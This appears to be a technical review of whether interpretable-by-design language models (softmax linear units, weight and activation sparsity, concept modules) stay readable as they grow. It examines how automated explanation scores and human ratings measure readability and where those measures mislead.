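# Testing whether interpretable-by-design neural networks stay interpretable as they grow

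## Constrained models and the claim that they stay readable

The people who train a neural network usually cannot say how it arrives at a given answer. Most interpretability research tries to work this out by analyzing the network after training. A smaller line of work builds restrictions into the architecture or training rule so that the network's parts come out easier to read. Such a network is called interpretable by design, or a constrained model for short, and a standard network without the restriction is called a dense model.

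Most of the evidence that constraints work comes from small models. A five-layer network that continues children's stories is convenient to study but has little practical use, so a good result on it matters mainly if it holds as models grow. Several research groups now claim that it does, or that it could, but they do not all mean the same thing by this claim or by growth.

### What there is to read

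A network's weights are numbers learned in training and then fixed, while its activations are numbers it computes for each input. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to its variables. Understanding a line of code requires knowing what its variables stand for, and by the same reasoning, understanding a weight requires understanding the activations it connects.

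The language models at issue are mostly transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and learn to predict missing or upcoming ones. At each token position a transformer carries a list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer reads from that list and adds its own output to it:

$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \text{layer}(x_{\text{before}})$$

Each entry in the list is a residual channel. Attention layers move information between positions. The other layers, called MLP layers, work on one position at a time and contain the neurons that most interpretability studies examine. Training lowers the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct token. Researchers in this field generally use loss to measure capability.

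Reading a model neuron by neuron would be simple if each neuron responded to one recognisable concept. Some neurons do, and are called monosemantic, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

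One proposed cause is superposition: the network stores more features than it has neurons, by letting them overlap. Take a layer of two neurons and three features worth tracking, say French, chess and cooking. The layer can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

- French: (1, 0)
- chess: (−0.5, 0.87)
- cooking: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the products and sets negative results to zero. If the text is in French and about neither chess nor cooking, the activations are (1, 0) and the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only French remains. If chess and cooking appear together without French, the activations add to (−1, 0) and both features are detected at half strength. If all three appear, the activations cancel and none is detected. The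 arrangement works well when the features rarely occur together, but it makes the network harder for a person to read because the first neuron responds to all three features.

The experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) produced triangles of this kind, along with pairs, pentagons and tetrahedrons, in simple ReLU networks. These networks formed both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. The paper leaves open how much of this applies to real networks.

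A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap after training. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is active, $b$ and $b_e$ are constant offsets, and $W_e$ holds the weights that compute the feature activations. Training penalises the squared reconstruction error and the total feature activation. The second penalty pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. In the example above, a good SAE would learn the three directions and rewrite (1, 0) as French at strength 1. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

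A low reconstruction error does not show that the dictionary matches the steps the model takes. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give this as their reason for building a constrained model, where the parts a dictionary would try to recover are built in from the start.

### Four kinds of constraint

The softmax linear unit changes the function that an MLP layer applies to its neurons. Each value gets multiplied by its share under the softmax, a rule that turns a list of numbers into proportions and strongly favours the largest:

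$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the effect with lists of four activations. A single strong activation, (4, 0, 0, 0), stays roughly the same, while a feature spread evenly across four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its value in each. This discourages spreading features across neurons but doesn't prevent it, and the version with competitive performance rescales the activations afterwards, which they suspect lets some superposition back in.

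Weight sparsity removes connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand stays nonzero, so a neuron can read from and write to only a few residual channels. People usually interpret these models through circuits, which are subsets of a model's nodes and connections that carry out one behaviour, though *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights.

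TopK activation sparsity leaves the connections in place and limits how many neurons may be active at once. In the Sparse Transformer that Korznikov and colleagues trained, an MLP layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big)$$

where $V_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\text{out}}$ are the layer's input and output weights and TopK keeps the K largest activations and zeroes the rest. Their main model keeps 8 of 8,192 neurons per layer at each token.

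A concept module works at the other end of the network, just before the output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the one that the company Guide Labs put into Steerling-8B, a language model of 8 billion parameters. The module rewrites the final internal state as

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

with $\hat{k}$ a weighted sum of concepts that have human labels, $\hat{u}$ a weighted sum of concepts that the model found without labels, and $\varepsilon$ whatever is left over. The output depends linearly on this sum, so each concept's contribution to a prediction is a number that anyone can compute. The layers that feed the module remain an ordinary transformer, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand those.

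Sparse activations do not guarantee monosemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried training models with sparse activations, down to a single active neuron, and abandoned the approach. Their counterexample has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

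The argument is sound for the toy model it describes, but that model has few neurons for its features. If it had three neurons, the conflict would disappear, because A, B and C could have one each and D could be represented by all three being inactive. The pressure towards mixed neurons therefore depends on the ratio of features to neurons, which nobody knows for real text. This is still a reason to expect that a model's size, and its width in particular, affects how readable a constraint can make it. Whether larger models would be more or less readable is less obvious, because they may also learn more features.

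### Three claims under one name

"It stays interpretable at scale" can mean any of the following:

- (a) The constrained model's interpretability score stays high as the model grows.
- (b) The constrained model keeps its lead over a loss-matched baseline, a dense model with the same prediction loss.
- (c) Growth improves the capability-interpretability frontier, the best interpretability that constrained models reach at each level of loss.

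Claim (a) is the easiest to test, since it needs no dense model at all. The trouble is visible with some invented scores, where 1 is a perfect score:

| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained model | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dense model with the same loss | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Lead of the constrained model | 0.20 | 0.00 |

A team that scored only its constrained models would correctly report that they stayed interpretable, but it would miss that the constraint no longer helps at the larger size, where an ordinary model is just as readable and probably takes less compute to train. A constrained model can also keep its lead while becoming harder to read. If its interpretability score falls from 0.80 to 0.60 while the dense model's falls from 0.60 to 0.40, it still leads by 0.20, but the large constrained model is about as hard to read as the small dense one was.

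Dense models' scores seem to change with size. Korznikov and colleagues scored dense models of three widths at 0.565, 0.605 and 0.667, from narrowest to widest, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Neighbouring confidence intervals overlap, so the rise is only suggestive, but it is enough to rule out treating the baseline as constant. In the human ratings that Elhage and colleagues collected, the dense score stayed near a third while the softmax linear unit model dropped from about 60% to 42% at the largest size, which counts against (a) and (b) together.

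The result for (b) also depends on which dense model is used for comparison. The Sparse Transformer leads by 0.26 against a dense model of equal loss and by 0.20 against one of equal width. Comparisons of loss depend on the same choice. In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (2026), a sparse model beats a dense one with the same number of active parameters (those in use for a given token), but only comes close to one with the same total number of parameters. For a concept module, comparison with a dense model may be impossible, because Madsen and colleagues define their interpretability measures on the module itself, which a dense model lacks.

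Claim (c) is the most technical and the easiest to over-read. Suppose the measure is the number of connections in a circuit, so that lower is better, and take these invented figures:

| | At loss 3.0 | At loss 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Small constrained models | 50 connections | 120 connections |
| Large constrained models | 30 connections | 80 connections |

In this example, claim (c) holds but claim (a) fails. The large models do better in both columns, so the frontier has improved. But people usually enlarge a model to lower its loss. A developer who moves from the small model at a loss of 3.0 to the large one at 2.8 goes from 50 connections to 80, and gets a more capable model that is harder to read.

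Gao and colleagues make a claim of type (c) for weight-sparse transformers. They add that scaling past tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable "remains a challenge". In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the same researchers caution that the findings are not guaranteed to hold for more capable systems.

### What "larger" can mean

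At least six quantities can grow, and there are different reasons to expect each of them to matter.

| What grows | Why it might change readability |
|---|---|
| Total parameters, zeros included | More possible places to put a connection |
| Nonzero parameters (L0) | More connections that someone has to explain |
| Width: neurons or channels per layer | More room to keep features apart |
| Depth: number of layers | More steps, and features built out of other features |
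| Training data: amount and variety | More features worth storing |
| Task difficulty | Behaviours that may need larger circuits |

Some of these plausibly have opposite effects on interpretability. Extra width reduces the crowding that makes neurons polysemantic, while more varied data increases it. A study that varies only width, on a fixed body of text, could find steady improvement without showing what happens when width and data variety grow together.

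Gao and colleagues obtained their frontier result by widening the models while keeping the number of layers fixed. When they also fixed L0, the number of nonzero parameters, the larger models had more total parameters but fewer connections per neuron. Capability and interpretability both improved, which is encouraging, but this kind of growth is unusual because it did not increase the number of connections a person would have to explain.

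Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 five-layer models at seven widths, all on the same children's stories. They scored the neurons of only one sparse configuration, so they can compare that constrained model with dense ones but cannot show how the constrained score changes with size.

Elhage and colleagues' models ranged from 1 to 64 layers, and the largest had about 50 billion parameters. Depth and total parameters rose together, so either could have caused the drop at 64 layers.

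Madsen and colleagues use scale to mean training compute, so parameters and data both increase with scale. The concept library stays the same size while the transformer around it grows, so the concept module falls from about 89% of all parameters in the 10-million-parameter range to about 4% in Steerling-8B. Any trend across the series therefore coincides with a change in the models' proportions as well as their size.

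These studies vary task difficulty less than any other quantity. Gao and colleagues measured circuits on 20 small Python tasks, each a choice between two completions, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Using the same tasks throughout makes the circuits comparable across model sizes, but it also limits the comparison to things that small models can already do, whereas people build larger models for the tasks that small ones fail. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

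## Automated explanation scores

A single layer may have thousands of neurons, and an SAE can have more than 100,000 features, too many for a person to read through the texts that activate each one. Researchers therefore usually have one language model describe each unit and another, the judge, test the description. The explanation score measures how well the judge can use the description to predict when the unit is active.

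### From activations to a score

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a typical version of the pipeline on SAE features:

1. **Sample units.** They drew 200 features at random from each SAE, leaving out "dead" features that almost never activate.
2. **Collect text.** For each feature they gathered up to 15 of the sequences that activate it most strongly.
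3. **Describe.** GPT-4o-mini read these sequences and wrote a short description, such as "math expressions".
4. **Predict.** A separate GPT-4o-mini received the description and 100 test sequences. The feature was active in 50 of them and silent in the other 50, and the model had to guess which were which.
5. **Score.** The score is the share of correct guesses.

Studies differ most in the last two steps. The original method, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023, is called simulation. The judge predicts a number $\hat{a}_t$ for every token, and the score is the correlation between these numbers and the true activations $a_t$:

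$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A perfect simulation scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. Predicting the activation on every token takes a lot of compute, and the early results were poor. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) sampled 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, and GPT-4's simulations of those neurons score 0.160 on average.

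In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo and colleagues had the judge answer yes-or-no questions instead of predicting numbers. In detection, the judge sees a whole sequence and answers whether the unit is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the sequence are marked, and the judge answers whether they fit the description. One example uses a feature for the "tight end" position in American football. A sentence with "tight end" marked fits the description, but a sentence about football coaches with "about" and "men" marked doesn't. Fuzzing therefore tests whether the description picks out the right words, while detection tests only whether it picks out the right texts.

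*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, uses detection. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, define its score as the share of test sequences that the judge classifies correctly:

$$s = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{test sequences}}$$

This is plain accuracy, although their text calls it "average precision", which is a different statistic.

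Suppose a unit has the description "sailing", and the judge sees 10 texts in which the unit is active and 10 in which it is silent:

| | Judge answers "active" | Judge answers "silent" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 active texts | 8 | 2 |
| 10 silent texts | 3 | 7 |

The judge gets 15 of 20 right, so the score is 0.75. That looks better than it is, since a judge who flipped a coin would get about 0.5. The chance correction rescales the score so that guessing gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1:

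$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{s - 0.5}{0.5} = \frac{0.75 - 0.5}{0.5} = 0.5$$

With equal numbers of active and silent texts, the corrected score equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, here 0.8 − 0.3. The correction never changes which of two models scores higher, but it can change how large the difference looks. In the Sparse Transformer study, the dense models' scores rose from 0.565 to 0.667, a gain of 18%. After correction, they more than doubled, from 0.13 to 0.33.

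The formula assumes equal numbers of active and silent texts. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features and their descriptions, has many test runs with 20 active texts and 5 silent ones, where a judge that always answers "active" scores 0.8. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two groups, which gives the same judge 0.5.

Twenty texts is also a small sample. If the judge's true accuracy is 0.75, chance typically moves the score by about 0.1 in either direction, which matters a lot for a claim about one unit but much less for an average over hundreds of units.

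### What strong activations leave out

Suppose the sailing unit's activations run from 0 to 10. Every text that activates it above 7 is about sailing, but below 7 it also responds to weddings, shoelaces and tax forms. If all 10 active texts come from the top of the range, the judge might recognise all of them. If they are spread evenly across the whole range, the judge might recognise only 4. With the same three false alarms each time, the scores are 0.85 and 0.55, or 0.7 and 0.1 after the chance correction.

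Both tests use the same unit and description, but the first, which bases its score on the strongest activations, misses the polysemanticity that constrained models should reduce. It could also miss a change with size. If units in larger models had more unrelated weak activations, the score would stay flat while the units became harder to understand.

Some studies sample a wider range of activation strengths. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which tests a structured language for descriptions, draws its 50 active examples from ten bands of activation strength. Korznikov and colleagues also test on sequences of varying activation strength, but they generate descriptions from only the strongest examples, so a description may fail on weaker activations.

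The score also depends on the choice of silent texts, which are those that don't activate the unit. They are usually random, and random texts are seldom close to the concept. For the sailing unit, a judge given the overly broad description "water" would do almost as well as one given "sailing", since few random texts mention water. Silent texts about swimming or plumbing would show that the description is too broad.

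Explanation scores measure only how well an explanation predicts when a unit is active. Wang and colleagues tested whether the scores also predict how useful a feature is for steering, which means adding the feature's direction to a model's activations to change its output. Across 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between explanation score and steering performance was 0.30, so the SAE with the higher explanation score steered better in only about 65% of pairs.

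### Scoring single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test descriptions of single weights. Each description has to predict where removing the weight changes the model's output.

The method first ablates a weight (sets it to zero) and measures how much the next-token prediction changes at each position in a body of text. A language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, then reads the most affected passages and writes 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns true or false at every position. For one weight in the sparse code model, the best function returns true on the words "import" and "from".

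Two checks then test each candidate $f$. Let $\text{CE}_0$ be the loss of the intact model, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, $\text{CE}_f$ the loss with the weight kept only where $f$ is true, and $\text{CE}_{\neg f}$ the loss with the weight kept only where $f$ is false.

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0} \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\neg f} - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}$$

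Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. Keeping it only where $f$ is true reduces that increase to 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Keeping it only where $f$ is false reduces the increase to 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The weight's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which here is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75.

A function that is true everywhere would get a perfect score without explaining anything, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any function that is true at more than half of all positions. This cutoff also limits random functions to scores of about 0.5, since a function that is true at a random 40% of positions recovers about 40% of the damage and scores about 0.4.

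They tested four models. The first is Gao and colleagues' sparse code model, with about 99% of its weights at zero. Drori trained the next two on the SimpleStories dataset. One is sparse, with about 98% of its weights at zero, and the other is dense, with the same architecture. The fourth is Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text. The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

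| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| SimpleStories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| SimpleStories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the strictest, because a weight's average over ten new samples must reliably exceed the threshold. A citation of the study is ambiguous unless it names the column. An earlier conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for the sparse models and 5–9% for the dense ones, which matches the middle column. The current abstract reports 12–31% for the sparse models, which matches none of the three columns.

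The gap between sparse and dense models widens under stricter testing, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim emphasise, but only when it is measured as a ratio. The sparse SimpleStories model's rate is about twice the dense model's in the middle column and about six times in the last, while the difference is about 8 percentage points in every column.

The percentages also don't reflect how many weights there are to explain. If 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, then 200 of every 10,000 are nonzero, and about 181 of those fail the strictest test. In the dense model, all 10,000 are nonzero and about 9,850 fail. For someone who wants to understand the whole model, this difference in the number of failures matters more than the pass rates.

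Weights with large ablation effects are the most likely to be interpretable. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that change the loss by at least 0.0001 pass the strictest test, while the dense models have hardly any weights with effects that large. For weights that change the loss by less than a millionth, numerical noise makes the measurement unreliable. This could distort comparisons between models of different sizes. If a larger model's computation is spread over more weights, each weight may have a smaller effect, and more of those effects will be too small to measure reliably. The pass rate would then fall even if no weight had become harder to describe, so comparing weights with similar ablation effects would be safer.

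The language of the descriptions causes a similar problem. One weight in the sparse code model helps determine when to close a string. Its best score was −0.98 when the functions describing it could look only at the current token, but 0.83 when they could look back up to eight tokens. Most of the functions Gemini wrote just look up a single token. If weights in larger models respond to longer stretches of text, more of them would fail the same test, and it would be hard to tell whether the weights were less interpretable or the Python functions were too limited to describe them.

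The four models differ in training data, architecture and sparsity, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave larger sparse models to future work. They say studying those models would show whether readable weights come from sparse training or are specific to these small models.

### How much the pipeline changes the score

Research teams rarely use the same settings. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the settings affect scores by repeatedly scoring the same SAE features, roughly 250 each from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The study varied the body of text, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description, one at a time. Gemini Flash was the judge throughout.

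Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If every feature kept its score when the settings changed, the ICC would be 1. Values below 0.5 count as poor.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
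|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The second row is the most worrying because only the sampled examples change. With detection, a feature's score on one draw is a poor predictor of its score on the next. Lists of the most interpretable features are also unreliable. For every method except fuzzing, the top ten features from one draw overlap with the top ten from another about as much as expected by chance. The low values for the body of text are less worrying, since a feature for code may reasonably score differently on Wikipedia.

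The four settings together account for more variation than the type of SAE does. Across all methods and both models, SAE type accounts for at most 11% of the variation, and in that case the body of text accounts for 50%.

Random errors in individual scores matter less in a comparison across model sizes, because the comparison uses averages, in which such errors mostly cancel. Averaging over 250 units shrinks them by a factor of about 16. Mean detection scores on Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four bodies of text. The SAE types may also have been about equally readable, in which case they explained little of the variation mostly because they differed little. A constrained model and a dense one may well differ by more.

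Errors that affect every unit in the same direction do not cancel. Scores varied by up to 0.033 between bodies of text, about a third of the rise in the dense models' scores in the Sparse Transformer study. An error like this is easy to introduce by accident. Small models often train on children's stories and larger ones on web text, so testing each model on its own training data mixes any effect of size with an effect of the text.

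### Right answers without the description

A judge can also score well for the wrong reason, because the position of the marks can reveal which examples are active. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. Each active example is a 17-token window cut around the feature's strongest activation, so the strongest token is in the middle in 91% of them, and that token is nearly always marked. In the silent examples, a random sampler with a fixed seed places the marks and almost never picks the middle token.

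A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models used as judges. Counting the marks reaches 0.969, because silent examples have more marks on average (3.6, against 1.9 for the others).

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. Their positions in the silent examples depend on Chen having guessed the right version of that code. If those positions are drawn at random instead, the middle-token rule scores 0.880, which is still above the judges' average. The counting rule doesn't depend on the positions.

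A judge could exploit these rules, but there is no sign that the judges relied on position. The middle token pointed to the wrong answer in 16 examples per judge. Eleven were active examples with no mark in the middle, and each judge accepted 9 or 10 of them. Five were silent examples with a marked middle token, and the judges rejected all five. Sixteen examples are too few to rule out that the judges used position. Judges did tend to do better on features where counting marks also works well (a rank correlation of about 0.3). They may have used the count, or features that activate sharply may just be easier to judge.

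Detection avoids this leak because its examples have no marks, but simulation has a different one. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating sequences first, and a rule that predicts activity throughout those five gets a correlation of 0.227, compared with GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 didn't have the order, so it couldn't have used this rule, but a score that such a crude rule can beat is weak evidence of understanding.

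Giving the judge the wrong descriptions is a good way to check whether its score depends on them. Chen cut new windows from ordinary text, with the strongest activation at a random place, and used a commercial model called Jev to simulate 49 features. Jev's correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so nearly all of the score depended on the descriptions. Jev had scored 0.478 on the old Neuronpedia windows, but those windows are also shorter and contain a different mix of examples, so the position of the strongest activation may not explain the whole drop.

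Leaks of this kind could get stronger or weaker with size. The number of marks depends on how many tokens activate a unit, and that may change when a model gets wider or its activations get sparser. Some invented fuzzing scores show what could go wrong:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right descriptions | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Shuffled descriptions | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Gain from the description | 0.20 | 0.10 |

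The raw score goes up while the descriptions become half as useful. A team that ran the shuffled test on only one of the two models would not notice the drop in usefulness.

### High scores from random networks

Passing the shuffled test shows that the descriptions fit the units, but not that the units reflect anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights, then scored 100 features per SAE with fuzzing.

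In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. A random network still turns the same word into the same vector each time, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to "Tuesday", and a judge can easily apply the description "the word Tuesday". When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector at every appearance, scores fell to near chance.

Measuring how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens revealed a difference between trained and random models that the scores missed. The spread grows in later layers of trained models, which suggests more abstract features, while features in random models stay tied to one or a few tokens.

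Heap and colleagues found that scores rose with model size in the random networks as well as in the trained ones. They suspect that the larger SAEs are responsible, since each of their features can be more specific and therefore easier to recognise. A rising score is not by itself evidence that larger networks learn more readable features, because the score also rises in networks that have learned nothing. This is the most serious threat to claim (a), that a constrained model's score stays high as it grows.

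Second, the gap in explanation scores between trained and random networks was wider in the small models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that these scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers quite well. That comparison was a reasonable check on the method at the time, but its result did not generalize well to larger models.

These numbers are for SAE features and may not apply to neurons in a constrained model, but running the same check on those neurons takes little compute. Scoring the constrained model before and after training, at every size, would show how much training adds to the score.

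In *Sanity Checks*, Korznikov and colleagues use a trained language model and randomise parts of the SAE instead. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a fully trained SAE scores 0.90. An SAE whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points scores 0.88 (0.87 in the abstract). They conclude that a high explanation score is not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

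This comparison randomizes the direction $d_i$ that a feature adds to the reconstruction. The explanation score depends only on how strongly the feature is active, $f_i(x)$, and the weights that compute $f_i(x)$ were still trained, so it isn't very surprising that the two SAEs score similarly. The more relevant baseline fixes those weights at random and trains only each feature's threshold and direction. About 30% of its features score above 0.7, which is well below the share in a trained SAE but high for random features.

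A count of readable units is a bad measure of progress. If 30% of random features pass some threshold, a dictionary ten times larger will contain ten times as many passing features without any improvement in quality. The share of a random sample that passes doesn't have this problem.

### What to hold fixed across sizes

A fair comparison across sizes needs the same pipeline for every model:

| Part of the pipeline | What to keep the same |
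|---|---|
| Units | Type of unit, random sampling, rule for leaving out dead units |
| Text | Source, window length, where the window is cut |
| Active examples | Number, and the mix of strong and weak activations |
| Silent examples | Number, how they are chosen, how any marks are placed |
| Explainer | Model, version, prompt, number of attempts per unit |
| Judge | Model, version, prompt, examples per prompt |

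The explainer's row has some of the largest effects. In the single-weight study, switching between four language models changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the tested models stayed the same. More attempts per weight also raised the rates, up to about 100 attempts for the sparse models. A team that upgraded its explainer halfway through a series, or had enough compute for only a few attempts per unit on its largest model, could therefore see a trend in the scores even if interpretability had not changed. But an explainer that is kept the same throughout may be too weak for the largest models.

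Identical settings can still select different kinds of units. When van der Ben and colleagues required exactly ten active examples per feature, they lost 51% of the features in Apertus-8B because those features were active too rarely. If larger models have more rarely active units, a fixed requirement will remove more of them, and the average score will increasingly reflect the frequently active ones. Searching more text for the larger models would keep more of the rarely active units in the sample, and reporting how many units were dropped at each size would at least reveal the problem.

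## Human ratings and prediction tests

The earliest test of a constrained architecture over many sizes used human raters rather than automated judges. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic rated neurons from models with the softmax linear unit (SoLU) and from standard models of the same sizes. The largest models were about six times the size of Steerling-8B.

### Two minutes per neuron

In a SoLU layer, large activations suppress smaller ones, so the list (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). At every size, the SoLU model performed like a standard model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, so the standard models are loss-matched baselines. The ratings are therefore relevant to both claim (a), that the constrained model's score stays high, and claim (b), that it keeps its lead.

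The raters were some of the paper's authors. For each neuron, a rater read about 20 passages that activate it strongly, with the active tokens shaded red according to strength. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The neurons came in random order, and the raters didn't know which model each came from. This was important because they were judging their own design. They rated 60 neurons from each of ten models.

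| Layers | Standard model | SoLU model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 16, 24 and 40 | about 35% | about 60% | about 25 points |
| 64 | 33% | 42% | 9 points |

Sixty neurons is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the lead at 64 layers is wide, from about −9 to +26 points. The lead may have vanished or may be as large as before. The evidence that the SoLU model itself became harder to read is stronger. Its 42% is 18 points below the average of the four smaller SoLU models, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 100 tries. The lead would shrink this much by chance about once in ten tries. The study is therefore better evidence against (a) than against (b), though the evidence against both comes from a single large model.

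Elhage and colleagues do not know why the 64-layer model did worse. They suggest that its neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise, or that something about depth or optimization may weaken the effect of SoLU. The first explanation matches their impression of the model, but the standard model's neurons should then have become harder to read too, and the proportion that raters could read hardly changed. The standard model's readable neurons may have been mostly simple ones at every size. Giving raters more time with the same neurons would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

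The size of SoLU's lead also depended on the rater. Two of the three raters found about 40% of the standard neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. The third found about 20% and 60%, twice the lead. That rater was apparently less willing to ignore weak activations.

### What the extra normalisation let through

SoLU on its own made the models worse. They performed like standard models 30–50% smaller, and the penalty was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues removed it by adding a LayerNorm step, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation:

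$$f(x) = \text{LN}\big(x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)\big), \qquad \text{LN}(y) = \frac{y - \text{mean}(y)}{\text{sd}(y)}$$

A layer of four neurons shows the side effect:

| | Before SoLU | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on one neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| Feature spread over two neurons | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

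The first feature's peak is ten times as high as the second's after SoLU, but less than twice as high after LayerNorm. The raters saw activations from between these two steps, while the rest of the network receives them after LayerNorm. A feature spread over several neurons would therefore rarely appear among the strongest examples, yet it could still have a large effect on the output. Elhage and colleagues suspect that LayerNorm improves performance partly because it lets such features be "smuggled through".

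To check, one of the researchers took a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron. The researchers worry that SoLU makes some features easy to read but others harder to find than in a standard model, so someone looking only at the SoLU activations could believe they had seen all the features.

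This could affect larger models more. SoLU alone reduced their performance more, so they may depend more on the features that LayerNorm restores, and the ratings would not show that dependence.

The SoLU models also had an extra LayerNorm that the baselines lacked, which complicates the comparison. In a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, the share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the baseline and the SoLU model. Perhaps half of the 25-point lead therefore comes from the extra LayerNorm.

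### Why coherent top examples can mislead

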